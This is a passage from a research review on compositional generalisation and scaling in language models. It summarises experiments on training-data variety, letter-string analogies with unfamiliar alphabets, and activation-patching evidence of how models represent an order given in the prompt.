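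Balaji and colleagues also trained the models further to design molecules with particular properties, using a program that scored each attempt. The total score over 22 design tasks rose only from 16.45 at 5 million parameters to 16.68 at 1 billion. Six tasks left little room to improve, since a 32-million-parameter model already scored 0.9 or more on them, but scores on two others stayed below 0.4 for every model. The researchers think that these tests mostly measure how efficiently the further training exploits the scoring program, and that a small model is enough for this.

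Results are also mixed for predicting the properties of existing molecules. *Empirical Observations on Parameter Scaling in Chemical Language Models* compared models of 170 million, 380 million and 1.3 billion parameters and found consistent gains from size on one task but not on all of them.

### New combinations of known parts

A more direct test of the hypothesis needs data whose variety the researcher controls. Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025), in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, built artificial tasks from a fixed set of modules. Each module is a set of numbers, and a task adds a few modules together to make a function. The model receives an input and a description of the task, and must produce the function's output. Sixteen modules can form 560 sets of three, so a researcher can train a model on some combinations and test it on the rest. *Compositional generalisation*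 means success on combinations absent from training.

Most of the models were multilayer perceptrons, a simple type of neural network without the attention mechanism that language models use. Given enough training tasks, larger networks consistently did better on new combinations. The result could have been different, because a larger network can also memorise more of the training tasks. The number of training tasks needed for success grew more slowly than the total number of possible tasks.

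The researchers also proved that a network can approximate all the combinations with a number of neurons that grows only in proportion to the number of modules. Memorising every combination would take exponentially more. The proof doesn't show that training will find this compact, general solution.

Increasing network size also helped when networks had to infer the task from examples, as in a letter-string puzzle, instead of receiving a plain list of the modules. Inferring the task required more capacity, but a large enough network still did almost perfectly on new combinations (R² of 0.97, where 1 is perfect).

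These gains required training data that covered the possible tasks well enough. Redhardt and colleagues tested several ways in which coverage can fail:

- If a module never appears in training, the network can't learn it.
- If modules A, B and C appear only with one another, and D, E and F do the same, the network generally fails when a task combines A with D.
- If a few modules appear very rarely, performance drops noticeably. A few very common modules do no harm as long as the others appear often enough.

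Increasing the network's size cannot reliably solve the second problem, because the training data do not determine the right answer. The researchers proved that, in this case, different sets of modules can produce exactly the same training data but give different answers when A meets D.

The first version of the paper, from July 2025, was titled *Scale leads to compositional generalization*. The later title, with "can lead", fits the results better. The researchers also cite nine studies in which larger models still did worse on new combinations and scale did not close the gap. They used artificial data because nobody knows the full set of parts and combinations behind real text, which makes it hard to say whether a real dataset covers them.

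For a model of fixed size, the variety of the training data can matter more than the quantity. In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) trained image classifiers to recognise two features, such as colour and shape, and tested them on pairs absent from training. Adding colours, shapes and pairings helped, but adding images of the same pairs did not. They also proved that two pairings per colour or shape are enough for a network to generalise perfectly to new pairs if it represents each pair as the sum of its two parts. The networks they trained represented pairs this way only when the data were highly varied.

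### When larger models need more variety

Other experiments count against the simple idea that size becomes helpful once the data pass a fixed level of variety. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to work out a rule from examples in the prompt. Each input was a list of eight numbers, and the output was a weighted sum of them plus some noise:

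y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₈x₈ + noise

Each task had its own weights w, which the model had to infer from up to 16 examples. The researchers varied the number of different tasks in training while keeping the total number of training examples the same.

With up to about 64 training tasks, the model behaved as if every new task were one of them. It compared the examples with the training tasks and predicted from the best matches, which is the best possible strategy for those tasks but works badly on new ones. With many more training tasks, the model came close to ridge regression, a standard statistical method that estimates the weights from the examples. Ridge regression is the best possible method for new tasks in this setting.

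In a model with eight layers, training on more examples of the same tasks improved performance on new tasks only when the number of training tasks exceeded a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768. Below that threshold, extra examples made the model more specialised to its training tasks and worse at new ones.

Models with more or wider layers needed more training tasks before they switched to a general method. A smaller model with four layers switched at about 2,900 tasks, although this estimate comes from a different analysis. With 8,000 training tasks, the smaller model could therefore end up with a general method while the larger one still relied on the tasks it knew. A plausible reason is that a larger model can store more individual tasks, so it can do without a general method for longer. This supports the view that larger models need varied data, but it also means that a larger model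 may transfer worse than a smaller one trained on the same data.

A later experiment found no such effect. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) varied the range of the training tasks instead of their number. If we picture each task as a point on a sphere, the training tasks came from a cap on its surface. Models began to succeed on tasks outside the cap once it extended about 120 degrees from its centre, which on an ordinary sphere would cover three-quarters of the surface. This threshold was about the same for models with two, three and ten layers.

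The two findings can both be true. A larger model can memorise more separate tasks, so it may need to be trained on more of them before memorising becomes impractical. Memorising may matter less when the training tasks are unlimited in number but come from a restricted range.

Size can also help slightly without much variety in the training data. *Facts in Stats* (2025) compared transformers with 1, 4 and 10 layers on artificial text. When the training contexts had very little variety, none of the models could recall facts in out-of-distribution sequences, but the larger models slowly improved on another measure, position accuracy. This improvement counts against the word "only" in the hypothesis. Greater depth mainly made the models learn faster, so a comparison that stops training early could show a benefit of size that would shrink with longer training.

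### The kind of variety that matters

Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained models with the settings of GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, on a puzzle similar to the letter-string analogies. Each model was given a sequence of three arbitrary tokens, such as *x y y*, and had to complete a second sequence, such as *p q*, by the same rule. The answer here is *q*, because the last two tokens of the example match. If the example were *x y x*, the answer would be *p*.

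In one version of the training data, half of the tokens always took the first role in the pattern and the other half always took the second, so a model could solve the training puzzles by memorising each token's usual role. Li and Webb tested the models with the roles reversed, which is similar to using familiar letters in a shuffled order.

Models trained with a vocabulary of 100 tokens failed this test, although they did well on new puzzles with the usual roles. Models trained with a much larger vocabulary passed it, even though each token had appeared in only one role in training. The main network had the same number of parameters in both cases, so the larger vocabulary was evidently enough to produce a rule that did not depend on particular tokens. The study didn't vary model size, so it can't show whether a larger model would have passed with a smaller vocabulary.

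Transfer between grid puzzles can be narrow when the training data lack the relevant kind of variety. In *A Systematic Study of Small Language Models on Abstract Reasoning Tasks*, Nishat, Lehmann and colleagues (2026) used programs that each generate many versions of one puzzle, with different colours, positions and grid sizes. They fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B, T5Gemma (about 2 billion parameters) and Qwen1.5-MoE (14.3 billion parameters, of which 2.7 billion are used for each token). The models also differ in design and earlier training, so the study is not a test of size.

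On new puzzles from the families they had trained on, the three models scored 54.4%, 21.1% and 32.8% respectively. On ARC-AGI, the original collection of human-made grid puzzles, they scored at most 3.5%, 2.0% and 2.75%. These are the best results from several points in training, so they overstate the models' performance. ARC-AGI puzzles may be harder as well as less familiar. A purpose-built model with 76 million parameters has done much better on ARC-AGI-2, so a low score is not inevitable at this size.

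Scores also varied widely among the trained families. Qwen3 did well on about 50 of 191 families, while many others remained near zero, so a model can have a fairly good average on familiar puzzles after learning only some of the rules.

In a more controlled test, Nishat and colleagues kept the families the same and changed only the size of the grids. The table gives accuracy in per cent, and each comparison uses test grids of the same size.

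| Model | Large test grids, trained on large | Large test grids, trained on small | Difference | Small test grids, trained on small | Small test grids, trained on large | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 65.0 | 24.3 | 40.7 | 68.5 | 51.4 | 17.1 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 42.4 | 12.7 | 29.7 | 53.1 | 36.4 | 16.7 |
| T5Gemma | 33.9 | 5.9 | 28.0 | 64.4 | 45.0 | 19.4 |

Every model scored lower on a grid size after training on the other size, and the drop was larger from small grids to large ones. T5Gemma, for example, scored 64.4% on small grids after training on small grids, but 45.0% after training on large ones. Nishat and colleagues instead compare each trained model's scores on the two grid sizes. By that comparison, T5Gemma trained on large grids seems to improve on small ones, from 33.9% to 45.0%, but small grids are easier for it in general.

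The researchers also increased the number of puzzle families in training from 60 to 193, with 50 examples of each. Accuracy rose from 39.3% to 51.6% for Qwen3, from 39.1% to 45.0% for Qwen1.5-MoE and from 7.5% to 13.0% for T5Gemma. The gains could come from the greater variety or from the amount of data, which also more than tripled. The experiment provides little evidence about transfer to new families, because all the test puzzles came from 50 families that were in the training data throughout.

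The same distinction between kinds of variety may explain why Llama-3.1 405B scored 52 points lower on symbols than on Latin letters. Its training text was no doubt extremely varied, so variety in general is not enough to close the gap. The text probably contained few tasks that required the model to use an arbitrary order of characters. In the terms of Redhardt and colleagues, the rule "take the next one" appeared often in training, but almost always in combination with a few familiar orders.

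A new alphabet may also be harder than a new combination of known parts, because a random order of symbols is itself new. A model can treat that order as a known part only if it has learned the more general skill of reading an order from a list. A larger model could learn that skill from fewer examples, or it could use its extra capacity to memorise the common orders.

Researchers could test this by training models of several sizes on letter-string puzzles in 1, 10, 100 or 1,000 alphabets, keeping the total number of puzzles fixed, and then testing them on an alphabet that none of them had seen. If size helps only when the data are varied enough, the interaction term b3 in the regression on size and familiarity should be close to zero with few training alphabets and positive with many. If larger models need more variety before they stop memorising, as in the experiments of Raventós and colleagues,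 b3 could be negative for some intermediate number of alphabets.

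## How models represent an order given in the prompt

A language model turns each token of its prompt into a long list of numbers, called *activations*, and revises them layer by layer. If the model can be downloaded openly, researchers can record these numbers and check whether items that are neighbours in a new order also have similar activations. They often look for the few directions in which the activations vary most, called *principal components*. A pattern in the activations shows only that the information is present, so researchers can also test whether the model uses it by copying activations from one run into another, a method called *activation patching*. If the answer changes predictably, that is evidence that the model uses the information.

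### Weekdays in a new order

In *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) arranged unrelated words in a ring and gave Llama-3.1 8B many pairs of neighbouring words. In an early layer, *apple* and *orange* had similar activations, as their usual meanings would suggest. By layer 26, the words' activations formed a ring with *apple* and *orange* on almost opposite sides, matching the researchers' arrangement.

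The researchers measured how well the activations fitted the ring with

E = Σ A_ij ‖h_i − h_j‖²

where h_i is the average activation for word i, and A_ij is 1 if words i and j are neighbours and 0 otherwise. E is small when neighbours have similar activations. It reached its minimum shortly before the model became much better at naming a word's neighbour.

Days of the week already form a circle in the model's activations. When Park and colleagues linked the days in a random new order in the prompt, the usual circle stayed in the first two principal components. A circle for the new order appeared in the third and fourth, which account for less of the variation. The model at first predicted neighbours from the usual week, but with enough examples it switched to the new order, even though the usual circle was still the strongest pattern in its activations.

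Park and colleagues also ran a preliminary causal test on rings of unrelated words. They shifted a word's activation along the first two components to another word's place on the ring. After this shift, the model's top prediction was a neighbour of that other word in 61% of cases, compared with 20% without it. Shifting three components raised this to 77%, so the first two did not contain all the information the model used.

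The reordered week is like a shuffled alphabet, since both conflict with a learned order, while the unrelated words are more like a symbol alphabet. The comparison is loose, partly because Park and colleagues gave many examples of neighbours, while an alphabet prompt usually states the order once. They also accepted a neighbour on either side as correct, so a model could do well without distinguishing the next item from the previous one. Letter-string problems require that distinction.

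The results for unrelated words were similar in Llama-3.2 1B, Gemma-2 2B and Gemma-2 9B. Even a small model can arrange words in a new layout, given enough examples.

### An order stated as a rule

In *Context Is King* (July 2026), David and Fomin stated the new order explicitly in the prompt, as in alphabet tests. They listed the days of the week in a scrambled order, repeated the list with arrows between the days, and told the models that the normal order did not apply. They tested four Gemma-4 models, three Qwen-3.5 models and Llama-3.1 8B.

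They recorded each model's activations at the last token before its answer, three-quarters of the way through the network. They then computed the rank correlation between how much the activations differed for each pair of days and how far apart those days were around the ring. For N items, the distance between positions i and j is the smaller of |i − j| and N − |i − j|. A score of 1 means the two rankings agree perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated. The table gives averages over 10 scrambled orders.

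| Model | Days, new order | Days, usual order | Months, new order | Months, usual order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4 E2B (about 2 billion) | 0.60 | −0.06 | 0.59 | 0.23 |
| Gemma-4 E4B (about 4 billion) | 0.72 | 0.06 | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| Gemma-4 12B | 0.81 | −0.03 | 0.54 | 0.14 |
| Gemma-4 31B | 0.87 | −0.03 | 0.81 | 0.05 |
| Qwen-3.5 4B | 0.31 | 0.24 | 0.46 | 0.38 |
| Qwen-3.5 9B | 0.10 | 0.44 | 0.60 | 0.19 |
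| Qwen-3.5 27B | 0.67 | −0.01 | 0.71 | 0.12 |

The largest model in each family followed the new order most closely and showed almost no trace of the usual one. Larger PaLM models were similarly found to be more likely to follow flipped labels. The score rises steadily with scale only for Gemma on days and Qwen on months, although David and Fomin describe it as rising within each family. On days, Qwen 9B kept the usual order and did worse than Qwen 4B. The smallest Gemma model also followed the new order of days much better than Qwen 9B, so family mattered as well as size.

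Park and colleagues found that the usual week remained dominant, but they measured at the words themselves. In Gemma 31B, the activations at the day's name also followed the usual week, and the new order became dominant by the end of the sentence. The two studies may therefore have observed different stages of the same process.

Performance also depends on whether the prompt gives the order through examples or as a rule. Llama-3.1 8B learned a new weekday order from examples in Park and colleagues' experiment, but its instruction-tuned version scored only 0.08 when David and Fomin stated the order as a rule.

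Gemma 31B also arranged arbitrary nouns, which have no usual order, in a ring when the prompt listed them and said that the last led back to the first. This case is closer to a symbol alphabet, although everyday nouns are more familiar than strings of symbols.

### Replacing one day with another

David and Fomin tested whether the models used the new order by replacing the activations for one day with those for another. Suppose the new order puts Saturday after Monday and Sunday after Thursday. They ask the model what comes after Monday, but overwrite the activation at "Monday" with one recorded at "Thursday". The model should then answer Sunday if it uses the new order, or Friday if it uses the usual one.

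They did the same with prompts that kept the usual order. The next table gives the share of answers that matched the substituted item's successor in the order the prompt called for. Each figure comes from the layer where the patch worked best. Chance is 0.14 for days and 0.08 for months.

| Model | Days, new order | Days, usual order | Months, new order | Months, usual order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
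| Gemma-4 E2B | 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.78 | 0.00 |
| Gemma-4 E4B | 0.89 | 0.48 | 0.95 | 0.67 |
| Gemma-4 12B | 1.00 | 1.00 | – | – |
| Gemma-4 31B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Qwen-3.5 4B | 0.73 | 1.00 | 0.74 | 1.00 |
| Qwen-3.5 9B | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| Qwen-3.5 27B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 |

In roughly the first fifth of the network, the patch changed the answer even one token away from the day. By about 45% of the way through, it worked only at the day's position. David and Fomin infer that between these two depths the model links the day to its place in the new order, though they tested the misplaced patch at only two depths. By about 70% of the way through, the answer was set.

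They conclude that small models can form a rough version of the new order, but only larger ones use it cleanly. They counted a model as using the order cleanly if, at some layer well into the network, the patch worked at least 90% of the time and the misplaced patch worked less than 20% of the time. Gemma 12B, Gemma 31B and Qwen 27B met this standard.

This is the most direct internal evidence that size helps a model use a new order, but the effect is smaller than the words "rough" and "clean" suggest. On days in the new order, the best-layer score rose from 0.90 to 1.00 across the Gemma models and from 0.73 to 1.00 across the Qwen models. Gemma's largest change, from 0.00 to 1.00, was in the usual order. A score of zero is below chance, so the smallest model must have kept giving some other answer. It may have looked up the original day's successor before the first layer tested, in which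 case the failed patch is weak evidence of how well it can use an order.

The table includes only seven models from two families, and the patching covered only two scrambled orders of at most 12 items. Models in the same family may also differ in training, so size may not be the only cause of the improvement.

The patch also doesn't show that the models used the ring in their activations to find the answer. The chain of arrows puts each day right before the next one, so a model could find the substituted day in the prompt and copy the day after it. Some attention heads, the parts of a network that carry information from one token to another, are known to copy in this way. David and Fomin accept that their test shows where the model reads the day, but not that the ring-shaped pattern carries the computation.

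Results for longer steps make it less likely that these models had a complete map of the new order from which they could read any position directly. When asked for the day one to six places ahead in the new order and made to answer directly, Gemma 31B was right 57% of the time and Qwen 27B 44%. Both were perfect at one step, which implies about 49% and 33% on the longer ones. In the usual order, they stayed near 100% at every distance. When the prompt told them to work through the order one step at a time, they scored 100% and 99% in the new order as well, so the gap between the two orders almost disappeared without any change in model size.

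A second patch replaced the number of steps in the question. Among questions the models could answer correctly, it changed the answer as expected in every case for Gemma 12B and 31B, but in 62% of cases for the 2-billion-parameter model and 46% for the 4-billion-parameter model. This is evidence that the larger Gemma models are better at more than finding the day that comes immediately after another.

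### "Next" and "previous"

Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2025), in *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models*, tested whether Llama-3.1 8B and 70B have a general representation of "next" that could apply to any list. They looked for attention heads whose output depended on the concept in the prompt and not on the prompt's format. The formats for "antonym", for example, were English word pairs, French word pairs and multiple-choice questions.

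A few attention heads represented antonyms and categories similarly in all three formats. The best head scored 0.75, where 1 is a perfect match to the concept, but no head scored above 0.16 for "previous" and "next". The formats for those two concepts were the neighbours of an item in a familiar list (Monday, then Tuesday), the letter beside a star in a row of characters, and the word beside a star.

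The formats for "next" arguably differ in substance as well as appearance, because the day after Monday depends on a learned sequence, while the letter after a star depends on position in the prompt. A model could have a general representation of list order that covers the week and the alphabet but not the star. Opiełka and colleagues also studied only one model family, and they acknowledge that their method finds only linear patterns.

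They link the missing representation to failures with new alphabets. Llama 70B solved 7 of 20 letter-string problems about "next" in the ordinary alphabet, 2 with two letters moved, 1 with five moved, and none with 10 or 20 moved. With symbols, it solved 3 of 20, where guessing would give 2. They left out problems about "previous" because its accuracy on them was near zero.

Each alphabet produced its own cluster of activations, with no sign that lightly shuffled alphabets were closer to the ordinary one. But the model also lacked a shared representation of "next" on familiar lists and the star tasks, where the 70-billion-parameter model scored 98% and 62% respectively, so the lack of one can't cause failure by itself. It may matter only when the model has no learned list to rely on, but the study did not intervene on "next" to test this.

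A later result weakens the link further. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) ranked the attention heads of two Llama-3.1 models and two Qwen-2.5 models by how consistently each head represented a concept across formats, and separately by how much patching it helped the model give the right answer. The top 20 heads in the two rankings had one head in common in Llama 8B, none in Llama 70B, four in Qwen 7B and one in Qwen 72B.

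Even when a model has a representation of a concept that holds across formats, its answers seem to depend mostly on attention heads other than those that carry it. The seven concepts in this study did not include "next" or "previous". If these two concepts work in the same way, a general representation of "next" might improve answers in a new alphabet less than one would expect.

### A circuit for repeated tokens

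Other experiments have found mechanisms that do apply a rule to arbitrary tokens. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Yang, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) studied Llama-3 70B on puzzles like Li and Webb's, in which the third token repeats either the first (*x y x*) or the second (*x y y*). Given two examples of a pattern, the model completed a new string correctly 95% of the time.

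Yang and colleagues identified three groups of attention heads that work in sequence:

1. Heads in early layers mark which role each token plays in the pattern.
2. Heads in middle layers predict the role that comes next.
3. Heads in later layers find the token with that role in the new string.

When the researchers patched activations between prompts where the same token had different roles, the answer changed as expected under this account. When they disabled the most important heads in any group, the probability of the right answer quickly fell to zero. The activations in the first two groups contained traces of the particular tokens, so the representation was not fully abstract.

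This is consistent with the findings about "next" and "previous", because a representation can hold for many different tokens and still depend on how the prompt presents them. The heads in the second group are largely the same ones that drive answers in other tasks, and Opiełka and colleagues found that such heads are sensitive to format.

The patterns also depend only on which tokens are the same. So does removing a repeated letter, which GPT-3 could do in a new alphabet, so Yang and colleagues' circuit could help explain why repetition transfers well. The circuit does not show that a model can find a symbol's successor, which also requires using the order in the prompt.

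*In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* traced the same kind of circuit in Gemma-2 2B, Qwen-3 4B and Llama-3.1 8B. With one example of the *x y x* pattern, Gemma was right 17% of the time. Replacing the circuit's activations with those from a prompt with 10 examples raised this to 88%. With no examples, a similar replacement raised accuracy from 1% to 56%. Much of the circuit was evidently in place already, and the examples strengthened its signal. A small model that fails after one or two examples may therefore still have the mechanism.

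The study also included successor and predecessor problems with three-letter strings in the ordinary alphabet. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Model | Successor, 2 examples | Predecessor, 2 examples | Successor, 10 examples | Predecessor, 10 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B | 89.0 | 17.6 | 99.8 | 76.4 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 98.4 | 64.4 | 100 | 100 |

Predecessor problems were also among the hardest in the tests with Greek letters and symbols. Here they are hard even in the ordinary alphabet, so an unfamiliar order can't be the only cause. The position of the changed letter may also contribute. The predecessor rule changes the first letter, which the model has to produce before it can copy the other two, while the successor rule changes the last.

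In Gemma, the leading heads in the second and third stages were the same for letter strings as for repeated tokens, but those in the first stage differed. Working out a relation of order may therefore need different heads from recognising a repeat, even if the later steps are shared. The evidence for predecessor problems is limited, because part of the analysis had only four usable pairs of prompts with two examples and none with one. The study did not examine the letter-string circuit in Llama or patch it between prompts with different numbers of examples, so it can't show why Llama did better. The two models also differ in family as well as size.

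The variety of rules in the training data can determine whether such a mechanism develops. Li and Webb trained small models of the same design on different numbers of rules, then swapped the internal representation of one pattern for that of the other. With a vocabulary of 100 tokens, the swap produced the other pattern's answer in 5% of cases after training on two rules and in 95% after training on ten.

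### Orders that a model encodes but does not use

In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model that has learned a new layout from its prompt can use it for something else. They studied Gemma-3 at 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters and OLMo-2 at 13 billion. Each layout was a line or grid of 16 or 25 unrelated words. As in Park and colleagues' experiment, the prompts showed only which words were neighbours.

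The models reliably gave a valid next word when they were continuing the sequence directly. They did poorly when the same sequence was in the user's message and they had to give the next word in a reply. Their activations reflected the layout about equally well in both cases, so the difference came from how well the models could use that information.

A second task was closer to a letter-string analogy. After learning the layout, the models were given examples that paired each word with a word one or two places away, and they had to apply the same rule to a new word. All four models did poorly, and longer contexts did not help. Their best accuracy was about 40%, on the smaller grid, where picking a known neighbour at random would give 33% under the one-step rule.

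When the prompt stated each word's coordinates, accuracy rose substantially, to more than 75% for some models on the smaller grid. The models could often infer the rule from examples, and much of their difficulty therefore came from using the layout they had learned. The words' activations also reflected the layout less well in the examples of the rule than in the original sequence.

The reasoning models in the study, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 (both from 2025), did better on lines but failed on grids. When given the coordinates, Gemini was close to perfectly accurate. Researchers can't inspect these models' activations, so it is unclear whether the models encoded the grid but failed to use it, or never fully worked it out.

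These results offer a better explanation of the failures with new alphabets than the missing representation of "next" does, because they distinguish representing an order from using it. They fit Claude 3.5 especially well, since it could answer direct questions about the symbol list but often failed the analogies. They fit Llama-3.1 405B less well, because it had trouble even with such questions. An alphabet prompt also states the order, so a model doesn't have to infer it from pairs of neighbours, though it still has to find the positions itself.

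None of these studies changed a model's representation of a new alphabet and measured the effect on its letter-string answers, so the internal findings suggest possible causes of the failures but do not establish them. A clear pattern in the activations can also predict performance poorly. Hosseini, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models* that the path of Gemma-2 27B's activations from one token to the next became straighter as the model got better at predicting walks through a grid of words. But straightness did not consistently track accuracy in tasks with a few worked examples, which are more like letter-string problems.

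The effect of size may depend on what the model has to do with the order. David and Fomin's larger models were better at finding the next item in a stated list, but Lepori and colleagues' 27-billion-parameter model still struggled when it had to combine a learned layout with a rule from examples. Llama-3.1 405B showed a similar pattern with symbols.
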